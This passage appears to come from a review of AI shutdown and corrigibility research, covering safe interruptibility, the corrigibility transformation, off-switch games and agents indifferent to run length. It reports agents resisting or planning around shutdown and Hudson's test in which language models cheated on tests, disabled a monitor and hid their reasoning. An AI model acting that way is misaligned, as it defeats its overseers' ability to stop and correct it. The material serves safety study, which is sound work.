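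Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover, during which the agent follows an interruption policy, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff, instead of its own. They call an agent safely interruptible if the interruptions leave no lasting bias in what it learns. The agent should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, which means that its own policy must converge in value to the best policy for a world without interruptions as training goes on.

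Whether an agent has this property depends on a detail of its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, estimate how much future reward each action leads to. After every step, Q-learning adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next action, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose a robot enters a room where its best action is worth 10, but half the time an operator makes it stand still, which is worth 0. Entering brings no reward of its own, and the discount factor is 0.9. Q-learning values entering the room at 0.9 × 10 = 9 because it ignores the forced action. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5. If the robot could earn 6 elsewhere, it would learn to avoid the room under Sarsa but not under Q-learning. Safe-Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa, updates its estimates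 with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced. They proved that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not.

These proofs require the agent to sometimes ignore the button during training, which an operator might not expect. The agent has to keep exploring, and if an interruption always took effect in some situation, the agent might never learn what to do there. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, the chance of ignoring the button falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits to a state. With the constant in their formula set to 1, the chance is 10 per cent after 100 visits and 1 per cent after 10,000. A smaller constant would make failures rarer but slow exploration. Someone who needs the button to prevent an accident might find even 1 per cent too high.

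The theorems give no assurance about an agent that knows about the button and plans around it. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with an agent whose discount factor is 0.5. It can stay in one place and earn 0.9 at every step, which is worth 1.8 in total, or move between two places and earn 1 at every step, which is worth 2. If operators interrupt it at least half the time in the second place, moving is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that allows for the interruptions when it plans will stay where it is, so operators will never get to interrupt it. Q-learning avoids this outcome only because it estimates the value of the second place as if the agent were always free to take the best action there.

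Arbital describes this as a kind of blindness that a generally intelligent system probably wouldn't share. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run such an agent. They offer it as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist being switched off. It does show that an agent can be very good at learning and planning without resisting. But the construction works because the interruption isn't part of the world the agent is learning about, and the agent can't rewrite its own program. The first condition doesn't hold for a system that can read about its own off-switch.

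Other assumptions narrow the result further. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa require that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover permanent shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the agent's reward is correct for its task, but people often want an off-switch in case the reward is wrong. They leave open whether every learning algorithm can be made safely interruptible, and mention policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, as a doubtful case. Policy search includes the policy-gradient methods commonly used to train language models. A stop that the agent knows about in advance, such as one at two o'clock every night, may need a completely different solution, because the agent should prepare for it.

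### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes on the harder case of an agent that knows about its shutdown channel. The paper deals with updates to an agent's goal in general and counts shutdown as one of them. Only updates that arrive through designated channels matter, so a stranger's message need have no authority. The method converts an existing goal into a new one:

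1. With every action, the agent may accept or reject any update that arrives, and rejecting costs nothing.
2. For each action, the agent predicts how much reward it would collect in future under the original goal if it rejected updates.
3. The agent receives that predicted amount as its reward as soon as it has chosen the action, whether it accepts updates or rejects them.
4. It receives a small bonus if it accepts.
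5. The discount factor is zero, so the agent cares only about this immediate reward.

In the example above, carrying on is worth 10 and disabling the button first is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent's options have these values:

| | Accept updates | Reject updates |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10.1 | 10 |
| Disable the button first | 9.1 | 9 |

The agent's best option is to carry on and accept the update. Disabling the button gains nothing because the agent could have rejected the update without penalty, and rejecting the update gains nothing because the agent receives the predicted reward anyway.

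The transformed agent cares only about its next reward, but that reward is a forecast of long-term results. The agent therefore still chooses actions with later benefits, unlike the impatient agent that Thornley expected to be of little use. The transformation also removes the reason for building the coin-toss arm. Utility indifference is based on what the agent would get if no press occurred, while the transformation is based on what it would get if it rejected any press that did. Having the arm press the button on tails does not turn tails into heads, so the arm adds nothing to the forecast.

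Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible, in the sense that a guarantee against updates would never change which actions are best. The goal also allows people to override an action halfway through. Hudson also proves that, until someone first requests an update, the agent achieves the original goal as well as it would have if it had been given that goal, and that no other corrigible goal can do better. Because the reward arrives before the action takes effect, the agent cannot use the action to alter its own goal and so increase the reward.

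The performance claim assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever the agent's goal. People may treat agents differently depending on their goals, but Hudson expects them to cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent. The original goal must also place no value on remaining the agent's goal.

Some of the weaknesses of utility indifference remain. The transformed agent would not repair a broken button if doing so lowered its utility by 0.01, because repairing it would be worth 10.09 and leaving it broken would be worth 10.1. The agent receives the bonus for being willing to accept updates, even if none can arrive, so the bonus gives it no reason to make the repair. The agent also faces no penalty for an action that serves its original goal but happens to disconnect the button. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block shutdown as an unintended side effect, and advises designers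 to ensure that disrupting the update channel always lowers the agent's utility at least slightly.

The proposal needs an extension to cover successors, the agents that the agent itself creates. The agent gains the option of rejecting updates to its successors as well as to itself, and it receives a penalty, larger than anything it could gain, for creating one that is not corrigible. This gives it a reason to build the button into a successor, but the penalty requires a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition to later work. Soares and colleagues distrusted explicit penalties because an agent with something to gain may search for an action that the list omits.

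A more basic uncertainty is whether training would give the agent the transformed goal or some other goal, as happened in CoinRun. Hudson argues that neural networks may naturally start out concerned with immediate reward and develop long-term goals only if training encourages them, but admits that nobody can be certain. The predictions could also go wrong, because a predictor rewarded for accuracy may favour actions that are easy to predict. Hudson suggests setting two predictors against each other to remove that incentive. The design itself adds a further risk, because it gives the agent a way to refuse shutdown without penalty and relies on training to ensure that the agent never uses it.

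Evidence from tests is still limited. In small simulated gridworlds, a shutdown request arrived in roughly 90 per cent of runs. Agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in about the same share of runs, while agents trained in four other ways did so in fewer than 10 per cent.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, without any training. Each received 64 programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating on the tests. The prompt told the models to cheat and warned that their code would not run if a monitor found the plan in their reasoning, which stood in for shutdown. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 33 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 100 per cent for GLM-5-Turbo. A prompt based on the transformation reduced the average to 1 per cent. Attempts to disguise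 the reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost none.

These reductions are large, but the prompts may explain most of them. The original prompt gave the models the goal of passing the tests without getting caught. The new one left out that goal and told them to think and write as if they were going to disable the monitor, but to leave it on. A model that simply followed instructions would have produced much the same figures. Hudson suggests that future experiments train a language model directly on the transformed goal.

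## Theory: agents that defer because they are unsure what people want

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to keep its off-switch working. Another approach tries to give the agent such a reason. The agent's goal is to give people what they want, but it is unsure what that is, so it has reason to listen to somebody who may know better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a mathematical model. Stuart Russell, a co-author, later presented the result as a step towards provably beneficial AI.

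### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a person and a machine. The machine is considering an action and moves first. It can:

- act at once, bypassing the person (for example, by disabling the switch),
- switch itself off, which counts as 0, or
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the machine off.

The person knows what the action is worth to them, but the machine has only probabilities for that value. Both receive the same payoff, so the machine has no interests separate from the person's.

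Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. A rational person allows it only if it is good.

| | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The general proof follows the same pattern. Waiting gives the same result as acting if the action is good, and the same result as switching off if it is bad. Waiting therefore never does worse than either alternative, and it does strictly better on average if the machine assigns some probability to both cases, even if it assigns a much higher probability to the action being good.

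The machine now has a reason to maintain its switch. If the switch is broken, its best option is to act, which has an expected value of 2, whereas a working switch lets it wait, which has an expected value of 6. It would therefore give up anything less than 4 to repair the switch.

The machine has this reason to wait only because the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning stopped the machine half the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is less than acting is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine never gains by waiting if it treats the person as a random event of this kind.

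### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

Acting is still worth 2, so the machine stops deferring once *e* exceeds 0.4. If the machine is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9 − 10*e*, so the threshold falls to 0.01. In both cases the threshold equals the machine's own chance of being wrong about the action. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, a machine inclined to act defers only to people it considers less likely to err than itself. If the possible loss is larger, it defers to people who err more often. With a bad outcome of −100 instead of −10, the machine that was 99 per cent sure would defer until *e* exceeded about 0.09.

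Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that a machine should sometimes bypass a person. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off-switch. They assume that other people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. The probability that the person allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With a β of 5, the person would allow an action worth −1 about 45 per cent of the time, but an action worth −10 only about 12 per cent.

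If the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*.

Here *r* is how much the person's probability of allowing the action rises, on average, for each extra unit of value, and *c* is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty therefore favours waiting only in proportion to how well the person can tell good actions from bad ones.

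*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to other beliefs and other patterns of human error. In the original example, the machine has no reason to bypass a person who allows everything, because waiting leads to the same result as acting. But if the person is overcautious, and stops more than two thirds of the good actions as well as every bad one, the machine does better by acting without them.

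Overly permissive operators pose a different danger. Conitzer points out that deference helps only if people can judge when to shut a system down and then do so. They may be tempted to keep it running because they benefit from it.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a machine that uses machine learning to estimate a person's preferences from what they communicate. The paper proves that the machine will never disable its off switch if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences, though uncertainty may not be enough. The practical advice is to avoid learning methods that estimate human preferences without measuring the uncertainty of the estimate.

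In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a machine that uses a series of orders from a person to work out what the person wants. They proved that the best possible machine follows every order only if the person always gives the best one. Otherwise, it does better by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the machine obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only orders that were the best available.

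They think some disobedience is desirable. A self-driving car should hand control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. But a machine that understands people poorly may also treat a sensible order as a mistake.

### A machine with the wrong model

Milli and colleagues think a machine's model of human preferences will almost certainly contain errors. They found that a machine obeys too little if its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant features. They therefore advise designers to give the machine a richer model than it seems to need and, for now, to err on the side of obedience. With one common method of estimating preferences, the machine should follow nearly any first order, so early disobedience can reveal that its model is missing something.

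*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, by Ryan Carey, gives an example in which the machine's uncertainty does not help at all. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximise a person's reward while learning what that reward is.

In the example, the machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes the person's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The machine can learn about θ from the person's instructions. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the machine values the risky option at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

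The faulty machine chooses the risky option whatever it learns about θ. An off-switch along the way makes no difference, because stopping is worth 0 and the machine expects at least 2 from carrying on. It is still unsure what the person wants, but every possibility it considers favours carrying on. In 5 per cent of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so people lose on average whatever orders they give.

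With a switch that works regardless of the machine's judgement, people can order the safe option first and then order a stop if the machine takes the risky one anyway. They get 1 if the machine works properly and 0 if it does not, for an average of 0.9. The protection disappears if the faulty machine can find a route on which the switch does not work.

Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when their other assurances have failed, so obedience should depend on as little as possible, such as one small, verified piece of code, and not on a complete model of human preferences. *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions a debate over whether the behaviour of these uncertain agents is a feature, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a bug, as Carey does. Disobedience is a feature in the car that ignores a child's orders, because the car is right about what its owner wants, but a bug in the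 machine with the sign error, which is wrong and which no order can correct. An operator may not know which kind of machine they have, so Carey's case for a separate stop seems strong even if uncertainty usually produces good behaviour.

### What each side knows

In the original game, the machine knows nothing that the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side some private information. Russell also co-wrote this paper.

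In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The machine has obtained some code that was written for one of the two versions, again with equal probability, and only the machine knows which. Running the code has these values:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
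| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always waits, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 should agree, because running it would be worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is therefore 1.

They can do better if the machine runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The person still refuses on version 1.0, which prevents the crash, and agrees on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best machine therefore bypasses the person in half of all cases, even though the person is perfectly rational and both have the same payoffs.

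Garber and colleagues proved that a machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows. It never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the machine does best by always asking if the person can see only the first digit. If the person can see the full version number, the machine does best by running one type of code without asking. The extra information lets the code run in every case except the one that would crash the computer, but only if the machine asks about just one type of code.

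Taking information away from the machine can also make it defer less, so an information limit does not automatically make an off-switch more secure. Letting the machine communicate with the person does not reliably fix this. A machine that can tell the person everything it has observed can always defer, but Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which allowing the machine one more possible message changed it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

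Garber and colleagues argue that a machine that bypasses people only when this gives them a better result is still a concern, because the payoff in such a model may leave out some of what people care about. They do not know how often cases like the file deletion arise in practice, and their proofs cover a single decision by players who make no mistakes. The examples therefore show that shared goals do not guarantee deference, but not how often machines will bypass people.

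### Machines that reason differently

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, asks whether machines would reason as the game requires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken waiting to getting free information. I. J. Good showed in a 1967 theorem that an agent should never expect free information to make its decisions worse. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by the rules of conditional probability.

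Neth doubts that future machines will meet these conditions. Designers may prefer a machine that pays special attention to the worst outcomes, or one that uses a range of probabilities when it has little evidence. Both kinds sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid information. Exact updating also takes too much computation in large problems. A sophisticated machine would account for the chance that it might update incorrectly, and even a small chance of this can make refusing free information rational in some situations.

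These doubts matter little in the simplest version of the game. If the person never errs and their decision takes effect automatically, waiting does at least as well as the alternatives in every case, so even a machine with an unusual attitude to risk has no reason to avoid it. The doubts matter more when the person can err, or when the machine must interpret the person's answer and then decide what to do. Even then, the machine might not evade its switch. For example, a machine that judged each option only by its worst result would switch itself off, because acting and waiting could both end in −10.

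Neth's other objection applies to machines that reason exactly as Good assumed. Neth adapts an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her real preference. But her answer may be misleading, because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If that happens more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob expects to do better by booking without asking.

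Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer, provided it can ignore what she says. At an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Listening and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says. Under Good's theorem, a machine therefore has a reason to listen to people but not necessarily to obey them. As a related weakness, Nalisnick notes that designers may find it hard to ensure that a machine carries out the action it proposed.

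A defender might reply that Rob is right to book even if Alice seems to refuse. At an error rate of 2 per cent, her refusal has only about a 16 per cent chance of being misleading, but she would lose 45 on average if Rob wrongly failed to book and only 5 if he made an unwanted booking. Neth accepts that booking is reasonable if Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But designers turned to uncertainty because they could not write down the correct goal, and choosing the correct initial probabilities for every possible goal is presumably just as hard. This is the most damaging part of Neth's case, and it applies equally to Thorstad's suggestion that an urgent stop request would change an agent's beliefs, because how much a request changes them depends on what the agent believed before.

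Another reply is that a machine might still defer in nearly all cases. Neth answers that even one failure to defer could be too many if the action is irreversible, and uses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. People would want a machine to ask before carrying out such a plan, even if it was quite confident that they would approve.

Good's theorem also assumes that learning changes only beliefs. Rob's question might change what Alice wants, and Neth worries that a machine rewarded for satisfying her could have a reason to make her preferences easier to satisfy. The machine could do this even if it left its off switch alone.

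### Machines with nothing left to learn

Even if none of these problems arises, the machine's reason to defer may fade as it learns. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference, after an article on the Arbital website. A fully updated machine has taken account of all the evidence it can get. The original example shows how the advantage of waiting shrinks, even with a person who never errs:

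| Machine's probability that the action is good | Act | Wait | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

Any drawback of asking, such as a delay, must be subtracted from the last column. A delay that reduces the value by 0.5 would not deter the machine from asking at 90 per cent, but it would at 99 per cent. Garber and colleagues cite work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showing that the main results of the off-switch game require human feedback to have no such drawback.

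The machine's reason to defer depends on whether it thinks the person knows something relevant that it does not, so that reason can disappear even while the machine is far from certain. Suppose it still gives the action a 60 per cent chance of being good, but the person's answer is now no better than a coin toss. Waiting is worth 6 − 10 × 0.5 = 1 and acting is worth 2, so the machine acts.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. In their game, the machine can learn about its objective only from the person's decision. A machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. In the example, a machine that could discover the action's true value from old records would get an expected value of 6 by doing so, compared with 5 from waiting for a person who errs one time in ten.

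Russell and his co-authors offer two replies. The 2016 paper argues that even a machine that knew exactly what people wanted could need an off-switch. People may know facts about the world that the machine lacks, and without them it could choose something that they know to be disastrous. This can give the machine a reason to defer, but Garber and colleagues' result implies that the reason disappears once the machine also knows everything relevant that people know.

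The 2017 paper, which Russell also co-wrote, defends the loss of obedience. It argues that a machine that has learned what people want should disobey a mistaken order, because people will be better off if it does. This is persuasive if the machine's final beliefs are accurate, but it does not help with a machine like Carey's, which has a fault that no amount of evidence can correct. More generally, a machine can be sure of learning the truth only if it gave the truth some probability to begin with, and a fully updated machine that is still wrong is dangerous.

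A machine may also defer because it doubts its own competence. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that gains nothing from being overruled, either as evidence about its goal or as a correction of its mistakes. For that agent, the human power to overrule it is only a disadvantage. An agent that is sure of its goal but expects to make mistakes still has some reason to keep people in charge. How long this reason lasts depends on whether people can still spot its mistakes, which may become harder as it becomes more capable. Clark says it is contested how often real systems will regard their goals as settled.

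Designers could try to stop the machine from ever becoming too sure of what people want, but this could make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a machine built to serve customers with varying preferences was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it less sure than that strengthened its reason to wait but reduced its value to the customer, and the loss grew with the number of actions available to it. Nalisnick adds that a machine that always saw some chance of harm would ask about everything, so people would lose the benefit of automation.

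This drawback may be acceptable for rare and irreversible actions, where a needless question does little harm compared with a mistake. For routine work, designers would have to let the machine act on its own judgement, and they would still need a separate stop, like the one in Carey's example, for when that judgement was wrong.

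## Theory: agents with unusual preferences about shutdown

If designers could shape an agent's preferences about shutdown directly, its deference would not depend on how uncertain it was about what people want. Designers might build an agent that does not care how long it runs, one that ranks obedience above its work, or one whose main goal is to be shut down.

### Agents that never compare long runs with short ones

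Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. In Thornley's terms, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it over the alternative, and lacks a preference if it chooses between the two at random. For an agent that earns money for a user, POST might look like this:

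| Options | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Short run earning $1, or short run earning $2 | Always chooses $2 |
| Long run earning $3, or long run earning $5 | Always chooses $5 |
| Short run earning $2, or long run earning $3 | Chooses at random |
| Short run earning $2, or long run earning $5 | Chooses at random |

The last two rows show that the agent is not indifferent in the usual sense. An agent that ranked the short run equal to the $3 long run would always choose the $5 long run over the short one, but the POST agent chooses between them at random. No single utility function can describe this behaviour, because it would have to give the short run the same number as both long runs, which need different numbers.

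Thornley compares the agent to a person who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefers mint with the chips to mint without. A person would start to prefer pistachio if the mint became bad enough (Thornley suggests adding raisins), but the POST agent would still lack a preference, however large the difference. Its preferences are incomplete, so Thornley's earlier theorem about how rarely ties occur does not apply.

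Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make agents do what people want and to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, staying on by manipulating a user counts as resisting shutdown, but staying on by satisfying the user does not. Thornley expects POST to be easier to train because it refers only to the length of a run. The proposed method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Thorstad reports that it worked for agents in simple simulated grids.

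### Why such an agent would leave the button alone

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses between lengths at random need not resist shutdown at random, because competent agents in use will not face a choice between one certain length and another. An agent can never be certain that people will stop it if it lets them, or that they will fail if it resists, so each action leaves some chance of every length.

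Whether the agent resists then depends on whether it would give anything up to change those chances. Thornley imagines an ice cream shop that gives away a flavour chosen by a spinning wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours would not bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Similarly, a POST agent should not give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this property neutrality and proves that it follows from POST, given some further conditions that any competent agent should meet.

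Consider a badly trained agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |

Resisting shutdown gives the agent one fewer paperclip for each length but makes a second step much more likely. An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist, because 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 is more than 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both columns, so it allows shutdown, even though its goal is still bad.

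Neutrality does not settle cases in which one action is better for short runs and another for long runs. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utility for each run length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 over the two lengths and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. Unlike an agent under utility indifference, it still gives weight to runs that end early.

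The argument holds only if resisting shutdown means giving up something the agent values. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because an agent cannot use the same time and energy to resist and to do its work. The agent might still block its off-switch by accident, for example by building a factory on top of it. Thornley recommends several independent switches, so that one accident is unlikely to disable them all.

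The case is harder if the agent would treat its own survival as evidence that it is powerful. Suppose it expects that, if it resisted and reached a second step, it would be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Under Neutrality+, resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt, which in Thornley's example raises its chance of a second step from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent. This reply depends on the agent interpreting the evidence in that way. Thornley also suggests making resistance less attractive to the agent, perhaps by training even a weak and patchy aversion to it, which seems more dependable.

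### Whether the missing preferences stay missing

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online forum post, argues that an agent with incomplete preferences may have reason to act as if they were complete, an effect researchers call trammelling. Suppose an agent prefers a good result to a poor one while the shutdown button is unpressed, but does not rank either against a press. It could commit to causing a press in some cases where it was heading for a poor result, and to preventing a press in equally many cases where it could then get a good result. The overall chance of a press would stay the same and the agent's results would improve. But people would no longer control which cases ended in a press, and that control is the purpose of the button.

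In a reply beneath the post, Thornley argues that trammelling can create preferences where the agent had none but cannot reverse those it already has. A neutral agent already prefers allowing shutdown to resisting at a cost, so it would keep allowing shutdown. It could learn to favour a long run over a short one only if it first faced a choice between them with certain outcomes, and competent agents are never certain of outcomes. Thornley adds that this is new thinking and might not be right.

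A related worry is that other parties could exploit gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent holding the $5 long run might swap it for the $2 short run, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for the $3 long run. It would end up worse off than it started, and might complete its preferences to avoid such losses. Thornley answers that the agent could instead make a plan at the start and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but designers only need it to be possible.

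Neither reply removes the danger from advance commitments, and Thornley accepts that neutral agents will sometimes make them. In one example, an agent will earn $2 over its first two steps, and a coin toss decides whether a third step would bring another $3 or nothing. People will probably shut the agent down before the third step if that step would bring $3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only if the third step would bring $3. The robot raises average earnings from $2.50 to $3.33 in runs that reach the third step and leaves them at $2 in runs that end before it, so a neutral agent builds the robot if it is free.

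If the robot costs $1, the agent does not build it. If both lengths count equally, the agent builds it only when the price is below about 42 cents. Thornley expects real commitments to cost enough to deter the agent, and adds that a neutral agent would not pay extra to hide one, so people would usually notice and could shut it down. This may be too hopeful for an agent that can write software, because a small program to act on its behalf could cost very little.

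### Small chances and reckless choices

Hudson objects that POST makes an agent act as if it were certain to keep running after a shutdown command, even when the chance of that is very small. In the investment example, if the chance of shutdown before the second step rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, the agent still gives up $1 now for $3 later, although the investment is then worth only 3 cents on average. An agent that had just received a shutdown command might therefore use its remaining time to prepare for a future that it will almost certainly not have.

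Thornley's closest reply to Hudson's objection is that designers can choose how much weight the agent gives each run length. If the agent values an extra $1 in a run of one length as much as an extra 50 cents in a run of another, it acts as if the first length were half as likely as the second. Designers can therefore give unlikely lengths little weight. But training sets these weights and, as Thornley defines the rule, they do not change with the agent's evidence. They would not fall when a stop order arrived, so Hudson's objection still has force.

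A neutral agent also ignores the risk that its behaviour will get it shut down. Suppose it can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and then another $100 if it is still running. It has a 99 per cent chance of continuing if it works and a 1 per cent chance if it steals, so working is worth $100 on average and stealing $3. The neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing earns more both if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and if it keeps running ($102 rather than $101). Thornley accepts this as a drawback but points out that people can stop the agent and retrain it to avoid theft. That should work for mistakes that people can notice and correct, but not if the agent's first reckless act is irreversible.

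The agent can still be careful about other dangers. Thornley measures a run's length by when the agent receives a shutdown signal, so being hit by a car does not shorten the run. A neutral robot that collects rubbish would still wait for a gap in the traffic, because if a car broke it, the run would last just as long but the robot would collect nothing more.

### Obedience ranked above the task

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, allows the agent an ordinary reward for its task but puts four safety objectives above it. The case for doing so begins with a proof about agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. It covers settings in which

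- switching off brings a reward of 0 at every later step,
- the agent can tamper with its reward, so that every later step brings more than twice the normal maximum, and
- some states that people consider catastrophic still bring a positive reward.

Nayebi proves that no single reward can make an agent meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button in every such setting. For example, suppose the agent can normally earn at most 1 per step, tampering raises the reward to 2.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Working normally is then worth at most 10, tampering is worth about 19, and switching off is worth 0, so the agent tampers and has no reason to stop.

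Nayebi's proof assumes a discount factor above zero, so it does not rule out Hudson's corrigibility transformation, which uses a factor of zero. The proof also assumes that tampering is possible and that the reward is wrong about catastrophes. It shows that no single reward of this kind is safe in every setting, but a particular system might still behave well in a particular setting.

Nayebi's agent has these objectives, in order of importance:

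1. **Deference.** It scores 1 for proposing an action and waiting for a person's answer, and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for changing the chance that the off-switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It scores 1 if everything it tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It loses points for changing the world on a range of other measures, compared with doing nothing. One of these can be whether its own objectives have stayed the same.
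5. **The task.** It scores points for useful work, up to a fixed limit.

Such preferences are called lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Nayebi produces the same effect with weights. Suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10 and the weights are 50, 30, 25, 21 and 1. An agent that acts without permission loses 100 points on deference. The most it could gain on truthfulness, caution and the task is 50 + 21 + 20 = 91, so acting without permission always lowers its total score. The weights guarantee this only because the task score has a limit.

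Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy is always to wait for permission, leave the switch as it was, tell the truth, and then do the task as well as these rules allow. The agent waits even if it is sure what people want, and even if the person makes mistakes or lacks some of the agent's information. It therefore avoids the failures that Garber and colleagues found in the off-switch game, but it must ask permission before every action.

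Obedience does not guarantee good results, since a person may approve something harmful. Nayebi needs two further assumptions, adapted from Carey and Everitt, to prove that people do not lose on average. The person must always refuse when they expect stopping to be better, and stopping at once must do no harm on average.

A trained agent would only approximate the five objectives. Nayebi proves that its chance of failure is at most the total error multiplied by a constant, which is about 1.2 at best for the weights above. If the agent plans perfectly and its learned score is never wrong by more than 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 4 × 0.01 × 1.2, or about 5 per cent. This condition is demanding because the score can vary by more than 200 points and the limit on the error must hold in every possible situation, including those that never arose in training. Nayebi also proves a limit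 on the chance of failure for agents that act over many steps and create successors, which again depends on the errors.

Even the objectives are hard to define. An earlier text with the same title, Nayebi (2025), compared the switch after an action with the switch before it, so the agent could lose points for changes that somebody else made. The later version compares the switch after the action with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

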